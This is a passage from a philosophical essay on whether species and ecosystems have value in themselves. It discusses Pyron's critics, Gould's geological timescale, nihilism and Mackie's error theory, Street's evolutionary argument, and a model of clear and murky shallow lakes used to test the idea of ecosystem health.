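Pyron's fourth argument, applied to a person, would mean that we should keep her alive only if she is useful to the rest of us. He clearly does not believe this, since he says that future people "deserve a happy, safe life" without asking whether they will be useful to anyone. He therefore owes the explanation that the Routleys demanded of Passmore.

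The other three arguments cannot supply it, because they apply to humans too. We are part of nature, our species will presumably die out, and something else may replace us. Pyron even lists the Neanderthals among the extinct species whose absence makes the world "no better or worse". If it would have been wrong for modern humans to kill the last Neanderthal family, the reason is surely something about the Neanderthals, such as what they could feel or hope for. We would then have to ask which other animals share it.

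His one argument that bears directly on biodiversity is that nobody raises money to save HIV or the malaria parasite, although they contribute to microbial diversity just as pandas contribute to the diversity of mammals. The obvious reply is that other considerations can outweigh a thing's value. Killing an attacker in self-defence, for example, does not imply that his life was worthless. But most people would feel no regret about losing the malaria parasite, and if they are right, adding to biodiversity is not enough to give a species non-instrumental value.

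Many of Pyron's critics shared his fourth premise, at least for the sake of argument. Tucker set aside the intrinsic value of species and replied that nobody knows enough about ecosystems to say which species people can do without. She added that poorer people are likely to suffer first from any mistake, and that most of us want to leave our children a beautiful planet. The letter argued that penicillin comes from a fungus nobody would have thought worth conserving a century ago, and that our grandchildren might know gorillas only from picture books. WYPR observed that the penicillin argument keeps Pyron's assumption that other species exist to serve us. Like the story about the pupfish's kidney, the argument also justifies protecting a species only until someone has tested it and found nothing. The letter's signatories asked readers to value the diversity of life "simply for itself", but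 gave no argument for doing so.

Coyne appeals to the beauty and scientific interest of living things, which he says are separate from human welfare. But his examples are mostly about people. He asks whether we would rather look at a cornfield or a forest full of monkeys, and he calls knowledge good in itself. On that view, a bird of paradise is valuable as a source of knowledge, and a sufficiently complete film archive might serve instead. His objection about suffering goes further, because extinctions often involve animals starving or burning to death, which is bad for them whatever people want. But this objection concerns individual animals, and it would not apply to a plant or to a species that dwindled painlessly because its members could not find mates.

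Safina comes closest to defending species for their own sake. He argues that extinctions deprive later generations of choices and that things we do not need make life worthwhile, but both arguments appeal to human interests. He also asks whether animals have no value if we do not eat them, and quotes the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who concluded from the beauty of creatures in remote forests that "all living things were not made for man". Wallace may well be right that their beauty did not evolve for our benefit, but it could still be true that only our benefit matters.

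### The argument from timescale

Gould agreed with much of what Pyron would later say about geology, but drew a different conclusion. He calculated that all the world's nuclear weapons have one ten-thousandth of the power of the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. Even under the worst forecasts of global warming, the earth would be cooler than it was in many periods when life prospered. He argued that the planet will recover over millions of years from anything people do to it, so it does not need us as stewards, and that people who say they are saving the planet exaggerate their importance.

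Gould did not think this made environmental damage unimportant. If the ice caps melt, life will continue, but most large ports will flood. By his reckoning, *Homo sapiens* was about 250,000 years old, so a ten-million-year recovery would take forty times as long as our species had existed. He asked what significance such a recovery could have for us, and argued that our reasons for protecting nature must come from the timescale on which we live.

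The philosopher William Grey extended the argument in 1993, in a criticism of deep ecologists who wanted to judge nature without relying on human values. According to Lynch (1996), in *Deep Ecology as an Aesthetic Movement*, Grey thought that anyone who gives up all human values, interests and preferences is left with too many alternatives and no way to choose between them. For example, more than two billion years ago, microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned many of the organisms then alive and made animals possible. Geologists can describe both results, but their descriptions give no reason to prefer the earth before or after. Grey concluded that stepping too far outside the human scale makes our moral horizons "meaningless" rather than wider.

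Tony Lynch, who later devised the jungle trail example with David Wells, accepts this as an objection to deep ecology as a moral theory. He thinks moral concern requires us to put ourselves in another's place, which we cannot do with a mountain. But he argues that deep ecologists can present their view as an aesthetic one. A visitor absorbed in a painting is attending to the painting, not wondering whether it would cover a bare patch on her wall, and afterwards she has a reason to want it kept safe. People can attend to wild nature in the same way. Lynch uses a distinction from Eckersley, similar to Williams's, to explain why this view escapes Grey's objection. He says Grey has shown only that our view must be "formally" anthropocentric, meaning that humans can hold it, and not that it must be "substantially" anthropocentric, meaning that it is designed to serve human ends.

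Lynch's reply also helps against the argument from recovery, since someone who loves a Rembrandt would not be satisfied by the promise of a different picture in ten million years. The reply is weaker for species that are ugly or that no one has ever seen. Lynch says that wild nature relieves the boredom of a world full of demands, which sounds like a human benefit. He could answer that this benefit, like the Glasgow nurse's pleasure in the tundra, comes only to people who attend to nature for its own sake.

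### Whether the shorter scale is a bias

The geological timescale is no more neutral than the human one. A sceptic may say that if the reasons for conservation appear only on a human timescale, they are just one species' prejudice in favour of its own century. But Coyne mentions that the sun will burn up the planet in about five billion years. On that scale, the recovery after the dinosaurs died out is as temporary as the squirrels on Mount Graham, so anyone who dismisses the squirrels because they will not last has the same reason to dismiss the recovery.

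A long view also includes everything that happens in the short term. A famine that leaves no trace in the rocks was still bad for the people who starved. Counting only the next hundred years would be a bias, and it would usually favour the developer. The harm of a mass extinction includes the several million years before diversity recovers.

A short timescale does not limit concern to humans either. Grey and Gould both speak of a human scale, which can mean a length of time or a set of interests. Changes over decades affect squirrels too, since a squirrel lives only a few years. Gould wrote that stable environments serve the comfort and decency of our lives "and those of fellow species", and called the squirrel worthy of preservation "in its own right". His argument rules out protecting the planet for the sake of its distant future, but leaves open whether we should protect the squirrels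 now for their own sake.

Pyron is more open to a charge of bias because he changes timescale depending on whose loss is at stake. He judges the loss of the toads over the time evolution needs to produce replacements, but he doesn't judge the flooding of cities over such long periods. He notes that Boston lay under a kilometre of ice 21,000 years ago and that geological forces will eventually overwhelm any effort to hold the climate steady, yet he still says that rising seas will drown coastal cities, "and that matters".

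## The asteroid impact and the claim that nothing is good or bad in itself

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid some ten kilometres wide hit what is now the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico. Soot, dust and sulphur darkened the sky, probably for months or years, so plants and plankton could not get enough light to grow. The animals that ate them starved, and then so did their predators. Roughly three-quarters of all plant and animal species died out, including every dinosaur except some of the birds.

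The impact lacks two complications of the last man's case. Nobody caused it, so people who think it was bad can't be reacting to someone's cruelty. No human lost anything by it either, since our species appeared more than 65 million years later.

Value realists can disagree about whether the impact was bad. Rolston would find much to regret, since the dead trees and reptiles had goods of their own and many lines of descent ended. A realist who believes only human welfare matters for its own sake would find nothing to regret.

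A subjectivist can judge the impact by present attitudes, just as Elliot found value in trilobites that nobody valued while they were alive. If she would rather the dinosaurs had survived, she can call their extinction bad. Someone who counts only suffering would object to the animals' burns and hunger, but not to an impact that killed only plants, however many species it destroyed.

Nihilists, who are error theorists about all value, deny that the impact was good or bad. They also deny that it was neutral, if that means halfway between good and bad, because they think there is no scale of value.

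The impact was not bad for humans. Mammals had long lived alongside the dinosaurs, mostly as small animals, and they became larger and more varied once the dinosaurs had gone. Without the asteroid there would probably have been no people. If "bad" meant "bad for humans", we would have to call the impact one of the luckiest events in history. But people can be glad to exist and still think the impact was bad, just as a woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad that they met and still think the war was terrible. She might even refuse to undo the war if she could, because she would be undoing her own children, but her refusal would show how much she loves them, not that the war was acceptable.

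### What "nature does not care" can mean

A common reply is that nature does not care whether dinosaurs live or die, so neither outcome was better. "Nature does not care" can mean that nature has no attitudes, that evolution has no purpose, that the physical world contains no facts about value, or that nothing matters. People often move from the claim that nature has no attitudes to the belief that nothing matters, but each step requires an extra premise.

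Nature has no attitudes if "nature" means rocks, weather and the evolutionary process, though many animals do have them, and a dinosaur presumably minded starving. This lack of attitudes does not show that evolution has no purpose. A thermostat has no attitudes, but it has a purpose because somebody designed it to control the heating. To conclude that evolution has no purpose, we also need the premise that nobody designed or directs it. Most biologists would accept that premise, since natural selection explains how eyes and wings arose without a designer.

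A process without a purpose can still have good or bad results, as when lightning kills a hiker. Evolution has produced creatures with purposes of their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that living things pursue ends, so people discover purpose in nature rather than merely projecting it. To conclude that the world has no value because evolution has no purpose, we would have to assume that only intended things can be valuable. Anyone who cares about humans would find that assumption hard to accept, because humans are also an unintended product of evolution.

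The last step is from physics to the claim that nothing matters. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), the philosopher Ray Brassier welcomes the discovery that reality is indifferent to life and human purposes, and thinks philosophers should stop trying to make the world meaningful again. But physics textbooks also leave out grammar and debt, and sentences can still be ungrammatical and shops can still go bankrupt. A subjectivist can accept all of physics and still think things matter when somebody cares about them.

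In *If Nothing Matters*, Guy Kahane explains what else the step requires. He starts with a story about the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest had read Camus and despaired, believing that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" was for. Hare said it expresses concern, so we can always ask whose. The guest had to admit that he was concerned about many things. The realist Derek Parfit later remarked that Hare had not tried to remind the guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter.

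Kahane points out that the guest may have been right. If Parfit is right that "matters" means "matters objectively", and Hare is right that nothing matters objectively, then nothing matters, however much people care. Brassier's picture of an indifferent universe therefore leads to nihilism only if it excludes every objective value, including any that physicists could not detect, and only if people's concerns are not enough to make things matter.

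Hare also doubted that objective values would make any difference. He imagined two worlds in which people care about the same things, one with objective values and one without, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie, in *JL Mackie Inventing Right and Wrong 1.4* (2017), an extract from his 1977 book, answered that something backs up people's concerns only in the first world. He thought the difference would be clearer when people's concerns changed. A man who had never cared about bogs could begin to care because he had found out that they mattered, but only if there are objective values. Otherwise, he would just have developed a new feeling.

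### Mackie's case against objective values

Mackie believed that our world has no objective values. Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, compares his main argument with an argument against phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things. Phlogiston would have to be something that all flammable things contain and release when they burn. Nothing fits that description, so phlogiston doesn't exist. On the usual reading, Mackie argued similarly that moral values would have to be "objectively prescriptive", but nothing is, so there are no moral values. The handout adds that his argument also covers beauty and artistic merit.

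According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, Mackie argued against the existence of demands that apply to people whatever they want and whatever institutions they have. "Go to bed now" usually means "if you want a decent night's sleep", and we withdraw the advice if the person does not want one. "Don't murder children" has no such condition. Suppose a surveyor records every physical detail of a marsh, including the depth of the peat and the number of frogs. If the marsh has objective value in Mackie's sense, the record omits a demand not to drain it, which applies to people whether or not they care. Mackie thought that such a demand would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect it.

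Mackie's two illustrations of this strangeness differ slightly. In Plato's theory, anyone who knows the Form of the Good is moved by that knowledge to pursue it. In Samuel Clarke's eighteenth-century theory, situations require certain actions, but people can presumably still refuse. The encyclopedia suggests that Clarke's version is the more charitable reading of Mackie. That reading also fits the marsh better, since people sometimes drain a marsh they admire.

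Mackie also argued from disagreement. Some societies approve of monogamy and others do not, and he thought it more likely that people approve of the way they already live than that one society perceives moral facts another misses. We might say the same of a farming people who consider marshes wasteland and a fishing people who revere them. Mackie also asked how a thing's value depends on its ordinary features, and how people might have come to believe in objective values if there are none.

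The encyclopedia describes two realist replies to the argument from disagreement. The first is that people agree more than they seem to. If the farmers want to drain the marsh because it gives their children malaria, they may share the fishing people's values but live in a more dangerous place. The second reply accepts that the disagreement is deep but explains it differently, for example by self-interest or ignorance. The argument is therefore not very strong by itself. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, treats both disagreement and strangeness as reasons to study the resources of ethical thinking more closely.

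The argument from strangeness is harder to answer. Some realists, called naturalists, identify value with ordinary facts, as chemists identify water with H₂O. On this view, the surveyor could record the marsh's value along with its frogs, and that value would not be strange. But like Hubert with Rolston's trees, he would know how well the marsh was doing without knowing why anyone must leave it alone.

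Other realists accept the demand and say that Mackie needs something similar. He presumably thought that people with good evidence for his theory ought to believe it even if they would prefer not to. If a fact can give someone a reason to believe something regardless of what she wants, it is harder to rule out that a fact could also give her a reason to protect something. Kahane mentions the error theorist Jonas Olson's reply that we can explain reasons for belief in terms of ordinary facts. Even if Olson is wrong, the realists have shown only that reasons independent of desire are possible and still have to show that a marsh provides any.

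Mackie may not have been a nihilist about morality. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (Berker 2019) argues that he rejected only objective values and accepted subjective ones. Berker counts forty-six places in the first chapter of Mackie's book where he says that there are no objective values, and none where he says that there are no moral values. This reading would explain why Mackie went on to defend a moral theory of his own, a move that the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared to proving that God does not exist and then asking whether he is wise and loving. If Berker is right, people who cite Mackie to show that the death of a reef cannot be bad have misunderstood him, since he thought that people invent morality, and they could invent one that protects reefs.

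### Why nihilism does not favour humans

The argument from strangeness applies to people as much as to ecosystems, so it cannot support the conclusion some people draw from the absence of objective value, that we should stop worrying about ecosystems and attend to human needs. If the surveyor examines an injured child instead of a marsh, he can record the broken bone and the screams, but an objective demand to help her would be just as strange as one not to drain the marsh. According to the encyclopedia, Mackie accepted that we naturally say another person's agony gives us a reason to help, but he thought a human institution makes this legitimate, much like the rules of chess or the practice of promising. A nature reserve is also an institution, and its rules can give a ranger a reason not to drain the marsh.

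Nihilism about all reasons denies even reasons of self-interest. Stockholm University's *What if nothing matters?*, which describes a research project on the subject, gives as examples of the claims at issue that you have a reason to get out of a burning building and that governments ought to reduce climate change. A nihilist of this kind who rejects the claim about climate change must also reject the one about the building. If no death could be bad, it would not be bad if an asteroid killed everyone next year.

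A critic of conservation could instead adopt a narrower error theory, which rejects moral values but leaves people with reasons based on what they want. Kahane observes that error theorists who recommend keeping morality because it is useful must rely on non-moral values of this kind. If no values are objective, these can come only from people's concerns. The nurse in Glasgow cares about the Siberian tundra as well as her own comfort. If her wish for a warm flat gives her a reason to act, the critic has to explain why her wish for the tundra's survival does not, and his error theory doesn't provide that explanation.

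A nihilist may say that people want things and marshes don't, so each person's life matters because that person values it. This is a real difference, but it makes the view a kind of subjectivism rather than nihilism. By the same reasoning, the lives of other animals that want to live matter too. Nihilism doesn't help the opposite side either. Someone who argues that all species are equally valuable because none has objective value is confusing having no value with having equal value.

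### What follows if nothing matters

The Harvard handout explains that if there are no moral properties, nothing is permissible or wrong. A lawyer for a logging company would therefore be mistaken to argue that because nothing is wrong, the company may fell an ancient forest. Similarly, if nobody had invented chess, sliding a carved horse across a squared board would neither break the rules nor comply with them. A nihilist can truthfully deny that felling the forest is wrong. Listeners will probably hear this as permission, because in ordinary life an act that isn't wrong is permitted. But the nihilist would also deny that it is wrong for protesters to put sugar in the company's fuel tanks.

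Kahane applies this reasoning to people's feelings. If nothing is bad, then it isn't bad that nothing is bad, so the Swiss guest had no reason to despair. Nor would he have had any reason to carry on as before or become indifferent. WashU's *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* describes a book in which Allan Hazlett considers an apparently opposite idea, that it is irrational for someone who thinks nothing matters to care about anything. According to Hazlett, the problem arises because desire is a kind of evaluation and can be irrational. The two ideas may be compatible. A nihilist who wants to save a forest may have conflicting attitudes, but if there are no reasons to do anything, she has no reason to resolve the conflict by giving up on the forest.

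Believing in nihilism could still change how people behave. Kahane argues that someone who came to believe that nothing matters would stop believing that particular things matter, just as someone who learns that there are no witches stops believing that her neighbour is one. People also tend to lose interest in what they consider worthless, as a birdwatcher probably would if she decided that birdwatching was completely pointless. Someone who decided that everything was pointless would therefore probably lose many of her concerns, even though nihilism gave her no reason to.

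Kahane thinks the concerns most likely to survive are those that never depended on beliefs about value, such as disliking pain, hunger and cold and enjoying physical pleasure. Moral ideals, long-term plans and personal projects would probably fade. If he is right, the nurse might go on heating her flat but cancel her donation to protect the tundra. Widespread belief in nihilism could then be bad for ecosystems, even though nihilism wouldn't justify anyone in harming them. It might also be bad for people, since few would build flood defences for their grandchildren.

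Kahane also considers complete paralysis. Some patients with brain damage can answer questions but otherwise sit still for hours without plans or worries, and one who recovered said that in that state "Nothing mattered". Kahane does not claim that a philosophical argument would do this to anyone. Error theorists appear to live much like everyone else, which is evidence against his milder prediction. He replies that most of them reject only moral values, and that people can sincerely assert a philosophical theory without really believing it. This may be true, but it makes the prediction difficult to test. The prediction also assumes that people's concerns depend on beliefs about objective value, and a subjectivist who already thinks that the tundra matters because people care about it has no such belief to lose.

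Kahane concludes that people have a practical reason to avoid becoming nihilists. They lose nothing by wrongly believing that something matters, but wrongly believing that nothing does could be disastrous. The argument works only if our existing values are more or less right, and it doesn't establish which things matter. Someone could avoid nihilism by believing only that human suffering is bad, and still not care about forests.

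### Street's evolutionary argument

The American philosopher Sharon Street argues against realism without accepting nihilism. Street (2006) begins *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their children before strangers and to repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. In her view, selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and people's considered judgements grew out of these under the influence of culture and reflection, rather than being fixed by genes.

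Street then asks how these evolutionary pressures relate to the objective truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, hoping that our values are true is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by extraordinary luck. A realist may answer that people have corrected their values through careful thought. Street replies that we can test our value judgements only against our other value judgements, which will not help if most of those are wrong too.

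The realist can say instead that selection favoured people who could recognize truths about value, as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast. Street considers this poor science. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so and left more descendants, which explains why people think this without assuming that it is true. Seeing a predator helps an animal survive because the predator can eat it, but it is hard to see how an objective value could affect an animal's survival. The realist's explanation also fails for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

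One of Street's examples is the belief that killing a human being is much more serious than killing a plant or another animal. Natural selection explains well why people hold this belief, whether or not it is true. Someone who uses evolution to dismiss the objective value of ecosystems therefore has to explain why the same argument does not also undermine the objective priority of humans.

Street does not discuss landscapes, but her argument applies to them too. Many people like green, varied country with scattered trees and water. Some evolutionary psychologists think such places offered our ancestors food, shelter and a clear view of predators, so people who felt drawn to them did better than people who preferred bare rock. This explanation is more speculative than the one for parental love, because taste in scenery also depends on upbringing and fashion. For example, many educated Europeans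 thought the Alps were ugly until the eighteenth century.

If the explanation is right, a person who looks at a green valley and feels that it is objectively good would feel the same even if it had no objective value. This also weakens the evidence from Moore's beautiful world, which he asked readers to fill with whatever they most admired. But the explanation does not show that the valley is worthless or that people are wrong to love it. It also does not account for the judgement that a desert or a deep-sea vent is worth preserving, since admiring deep-sea vents did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. A realist might argue that this makes such judgements more trustworthy. Street would answer that people reached them by reflecting on older values that selection had already shaped.

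Realists also commonly reply that Street's argument would refute realism about reasons for belief, which seems much harder to give up (Harvard University, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, 2011). Street suspects that it would, so she may accept this consequence. A realist can also say that pain is the exception, because anyone who feels it can tell that it is bad. Street asks what the realist means by pain. If it is only a sensation, a patient who came to enjoy that sensation after taking a drug would have no reason to stop it. If it is a sensation that the creature dislikes, its badness depends partly on the creature's attitude.

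A realist could accept that pain involves dislike and still hold that it is objectively bad for any creature to have a sensation it dislikes. This realism would be more modest than the one Street attacks, and pain is probably the best case for defending it. It would imply that the asteroid impact was bad for the animals that burned or starved, but not that the loss of plant species was bad. It would also give human pain no special status.

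### What subjectivists and constructivists can keep

Street thinks people should give up realism but keep their values. She sketches a constructivist alternative, on which a person's reasons for action depend on what they would judge those reasons to be in "reflective equilibrium". A person reaches this state by adjusting their value judgements until they fit one another and the facts. It doesn't matter that evolution gave the person many of their initial judgements, because on this view there is no independent truth that those judgements could fail to match.

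A constructivist can therefore say that people make mistakes about ecosystems. Suppose a councillor fought to save the medieval inn because of its age, but votes to drain the much older bog, which he thinks is empty and ugly. If he learned how old the bog was and thought about it carefully, he might find that his own values required him to protect it. If so, his vote was a mistake, even though he sincerely approved of draining the bog. Street says someone can come to value a thing because she recognizes that it has value independent of her, as long as she does not take this in the realist's sense. Simpler kinds of subjectivism leave less room for error, but even if one of them is true, Jill can still campaign for her river.

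Both have to give up the claim that everyone who does not care about ecosystems is mistaken. If the councillor's values were perfectly consistent and none of them gave him a reason to keep the bog, a constructivist could oppose him but could not say he had overlooked a reason of his own. The same would be true of a perfectly consistent person who cared nothing for strangers. Some people will consider that a good reason to reject constructivism, but it does not justify accepting constructivism about bogs while rejecting it about human beings.

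Street writes that "Before life began, nothing was valuable". By the time the asteroid hit, animals had been wanting things for hundreds of millions of years. A dinosaur sitting on her eggs presumably felt some urge to protect them, and if this counts as a simple kind of valuing, the loss of her nest was bad from her point of view. But no dinosaur cared how many fern species there were, so a constructivist can call the loss of the ferns bad only from the point of view of creatures who evolved much later, partly because of the impact.

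## Clear lakes, murky lakes and the idea of ecosystem health

A vet who says a dog is sick is reporting a fact about the dog that doesn't depend on what its owner wants. Ecologists, politicians and newspapers also describe ecosystems as healthy or sick. If they too are reporting facts, we can judge ecosystems without appealing to what humans want. Shallow lakes are a good test because a lake can settle into either a clear or a murky state with the same supply of nutrients, and people nearly always call the clear state healthy.

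In the clear state, plants cover much of the lake bed, while in the murky state, algae fill the water and few plants grow beneath the surface. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains how each state sustains itself. Plants hold down the mud, take up nutrients, and give water fleas somewhere to hide from fish. The water fleas eat algae, so the water stays clear and the plants get enough light. If the plants disappear, waves stir up the bare mud, and fish eat most of the water fleas and churn up more mud as they search for food. The algae multiply and shade the lake bed, so the plants cannot grow back.

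Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands has been both clear and murky. Engineers created it in 1957 while reclaiming land from a larger lake. It covers about 30 square kilometres but averages only 1.5 metres deep. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues describe its history in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. At first people could see the bottom everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts, which are algae that look and grow like plants, formed meadows there. Sewage works and streams from farmland then brought in more and more phosphorus. The stoneworts vanished around 1970, when phosphorus levels were above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and blooms of cyanobacteria (microbes that photosynthesize) took over.

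In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus supply by about two-thirds. The blooms soon shrank, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. The first stoneworts returned only around 1990, when phosphorus had fallen below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had died out. For some years the water was clear above the stoneworts and murky elsewhere. Fishing crews then removed much of the bream, zebra mussels came back and filtered out algae, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear. At phosphorus levels between 0.10 and 0.20, the lake could apparently be either clear or murky, depending on which it had been before.

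Ibelings and colleagues warn that field data alone cannot prove what caused these changes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes shallow lakes as classic systems for studying sudden shifts, but ecologists disagree about how many lakes have two stable states. When researchers average several years of measurements, the amount of algae in many lakes follows nutrient supply quite smoothly. For the question about health, it is enough if some lakes behave as Lake Veluwe seems to have.

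### A model of the two states

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, capture this behaviour in one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the nutrient level in the water. Most of these nutrients are inside the floating algae that make the lake murky. The expression dx/dt is the speed at which x is changing. The other letters describe the lake's circumstances:

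- a is the rate at which nutrients enter from outside, for example from sewage.
- b is the proportion of the nutrients in the water that the lake loses per unit of time.
- r is the fastest rate at which nutrients can return to the water from within the lake, for example from the mud.
- h is the nutrient level at which this recycling reaches half its fastest rate.
- p determines how abruptly recycling increases around h.

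If we set a = 0.5, b = r = h = 1 and p = 8, in arbitrary units, we can work out how fast the nutrient level changes from any starting point.

| Nutrient level x | Supply a | Loss bx | Recycling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| 1.45 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.95 | about 0 |

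Gains balance losses at about 0.50, 1 and 1.45, so these are the equilibria. A lake at exactly 1 would stay there if nothing disturbed it. But a small rise in x from 1 increases recycling twice as much as it increases losses, so x keeps rising until it reaches 1.45. After a small fall, losses exceed gains and x drops to 0.50. The equilibrium at 1 is therefore unstable. The other two are stable, because the lake returns to them after a small disturbance. Scheffer compares the lake to a marble on a surface with two valleys and a hill between them.

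The same numbers explain why Lake Veluwe took so long to recover. If a rises slowly from 0.5, the clear lake changes little until a passes about 0.66. Then the clear equilibrium disappears and x climbs to about 1.6. Bringing a back to 0.5 lowers x only to 1.45, and the lake stays murky until a falls below about 0.39. Ecologists call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Managers can sometimes speed up recovery by removing most of the fish, which pushes the marble over the hill.

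We can use the model to predict which states will last, but not to decide which is better. Scheffer and colleagues introduce x as an "unwanted" property, in quotation marks, and note that the equation could also describe a region turning into desert, with x as bare soil. A company that grew algae for fish feed could call x wanted, and the equilibria would be the same.

### Whether "healthy" names a fact about the lake

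People who use lakes do not all prefer the clear state, which counts against the suspicion that a healthy lake is just one that is good for swimming and fishing. According to Scheffer, anglers and boaters often find dense weedbeds a nuisance, and when weed control programmes remove the plants, the water tends to become much murkier. An angler who likes catching bream may admit that his lake is unhealthy and still hope that it stays that way.

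The word "healthy" could still express a preference of another kind. A groundsman calls a lawn healthy if it is evenly green and has no clover, even though grass and clover may thrive together. Whether a lawn meets his standard is a matter of fact, but he has that standard because of what people want from lawns.

According to Ibelings and colleagues, the official standard for Dutch lakes, or "reference situation", is clear water with abundant plants, and a European Union directive required lakes at least to approach it by 2015. An inspector can test a lake against this standard without consulting her own tastes. We still need to ask whether there was any reason for choosing it besides what people want from lakes.

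### Stability and history

Many philosophers have hoped that stability could be the standard. According to OpenMind, Leopold, Callicott and Rolston were among those who accepted some version of the balance of nature, and Rolston called homeostasis, the tendency to keep conditions steady, "the paramount law in ecological theory". Morrow reports that twentieth-century research replaced this picture with more complicated ones. Many species are interchangeable within an ecosystem, and when important species disappear, a prairie may turn into a forest instead of collapsing.

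Even where ecosystems are stable, stability does not distinguish the states that people call healthy, since both valleys in the model are stable. If we judged health by resilience, meaning the size of the disturbance a state can absorb, the murky lake could be much healthier than the clear one. With a = 0.5, the two are about equally resilient, since the clear lake is 0.50 away from the top of the hill and the murky lake is 0.45 away. If a rises to 0.6, the equilibria move to about 0.62, 0.90 and 1.57, so the clear lake can absorb a rise of only 0.28, while the murky lake can absorb a fall of 0.67.

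The diver's reef raises the same problem. Scheffer and colleagues describe how heavy fishing in the Caribbean removed the fish that ate algae, leaving sea urchins to control it. When a disease killed most of the urchins, algae smothered the reefs. Adult algae are unappetizing and stop young corals from settling, so this state is hard to reverse. They recommend maintaining the resilience of "desired ecosystem states", but someone must first decide which states are desired.

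If a healthy ecosystem is one that has kept or regained its historical condition, it is hard to say what a healthy Lake Veluwe would be. Until 1932 the site lay under a shallow inlet of the North Sea. The new lake was clear for about thirteen years and then murky for about fifteen. Its present clarity depends partly on zebra mussels, which reached the Netherlands only in the nineteenth century, and on people who control its phosphorus and fish. Williams makes a more general point in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, that nature is no longer uncontrolled once we preserve it.

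Older ecosystems have more history to choose from, but that history may include several different conditions. Some lakes have switched repeatedly between clear and murky with no obvious outside cause. Nobody considers the Sahara unhealthy for being a desert, but much of it had lakes and extensive vegetation until about 5,000 years ago, when a gradual change in the earth's orbit apparently triggered a sudden shift.

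A lake's past is useful evidence of what can live there without sewage. Its history may also be a reason to value it, like the age of the ancient forest. But restoring a lake to its past condition does not necessarily make it healthy, just as a woman who has had asthma since birth is not healthy when a doctor returns her to her usual state.

### Diversity and complexity

Scheffer and colleagues say that lakes lose animal diversity when their plants disappear. Clear lakes may seem healthier than murky ones because more kinds of animal live in them, but different measures of diversity can give conflicting results.

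The simplest measure is the number of species. Ecologists also use the Shannon index, which takes account of how common each species is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of individuals that belong to species i, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding the results for all species. Roughly, the index measures how hard it is to guess the species of an individual picked at random.

Suppose a pond has ten species of snail, one with 91 per cent of the individuals and nine with 1 per cent each. The common species contributes 0.09 to the index and the nine rare ones together contribute 0.41, so the total is 0.50. Another pond has five equally common species, so its index is ln 5, or 1.61. The first pond has twice as many species but less than a third of the other's score.

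Suppose that a disease kills nine-tenths of the common snails in the first pond and leaves the rare ones alone. The index rises from 0.50 to about 1.79, higher than in the five-species pond, although the only change is that many snails have died. The choice between the ponds depends on why we care about diversity. Someone who wants to prevent extinctions should probably count species, while someone interested in the variety a visitor would notice might use the index.

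Other measures add conflicts. In *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, Morrow (2022) cites evidence that an ecosystem's behaviour depends more on the variety of things its species do than on the number of species. She also distinguishes diversity within a community, differences between communities, and the total diversity of a region. As Tucker's example of spreading weeds showed, diversity within a community can hold steady while the region's total diversity falls.

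We may not be able to rank these measures by asking which kind of diversity keeps an ecosystem working. Morrow reports that experiments have generally found a link between diversity and various measures of how ecosystems function. But many of those experiments used small, artificially simple plots, and sometimes one or a few dominant species seem to account for a community's stability. Ibelings and colleagues likewise think that the clarity of Lake Veluwe depends heavily on stoneworts and zebra mussels. The murky state also works, in the sense that it persists.

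More diversity does not always make an ecosystem healthier, even in the ordinary sense of the word. A raised bog has few plant species because its water is acidic and poor in nutrients. Lime and fertilizer would allow more species to grow there, but most ecologists would say they had damaged the bog. If we valued a variety of habitats, we might prefer Lake Veluwe as it was around 1990, with clear and murky water side by side.

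Complexity is even harder to use as a standard. If we measure it by counting the connections in a food web, a lake becomes more complex when its ducks pick up three new kinds of parasitic worm, but hardly anyone would call the lake healthier. If we measure it by the length of a complete description, a heap of rubble might score as highly as a reef, because the stones lie at random and each one has to be described separately. Complexity can also conflict with stability. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May showed that randomly assembled model ecosystems become less likely to be stable as they gain species and connections.

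People can still value diversity or complexity for its own sake. But if they call a lake healthy because it has more of what they value, "healthy" adds nothing to that value judgement.

### Goals and by-products

A dog's heart, lungs and immune system work in ways that keep it alive, and when they fail, the dog is worse off by a standard nobody chose. A lake could be healthy in the same sense if it had a good of its own. Lake Veluwe sometimes behaves as if it had the goal of staying clear. Dredging and very heavy rain clouded the water in 2002, and it cleared again from the following year.

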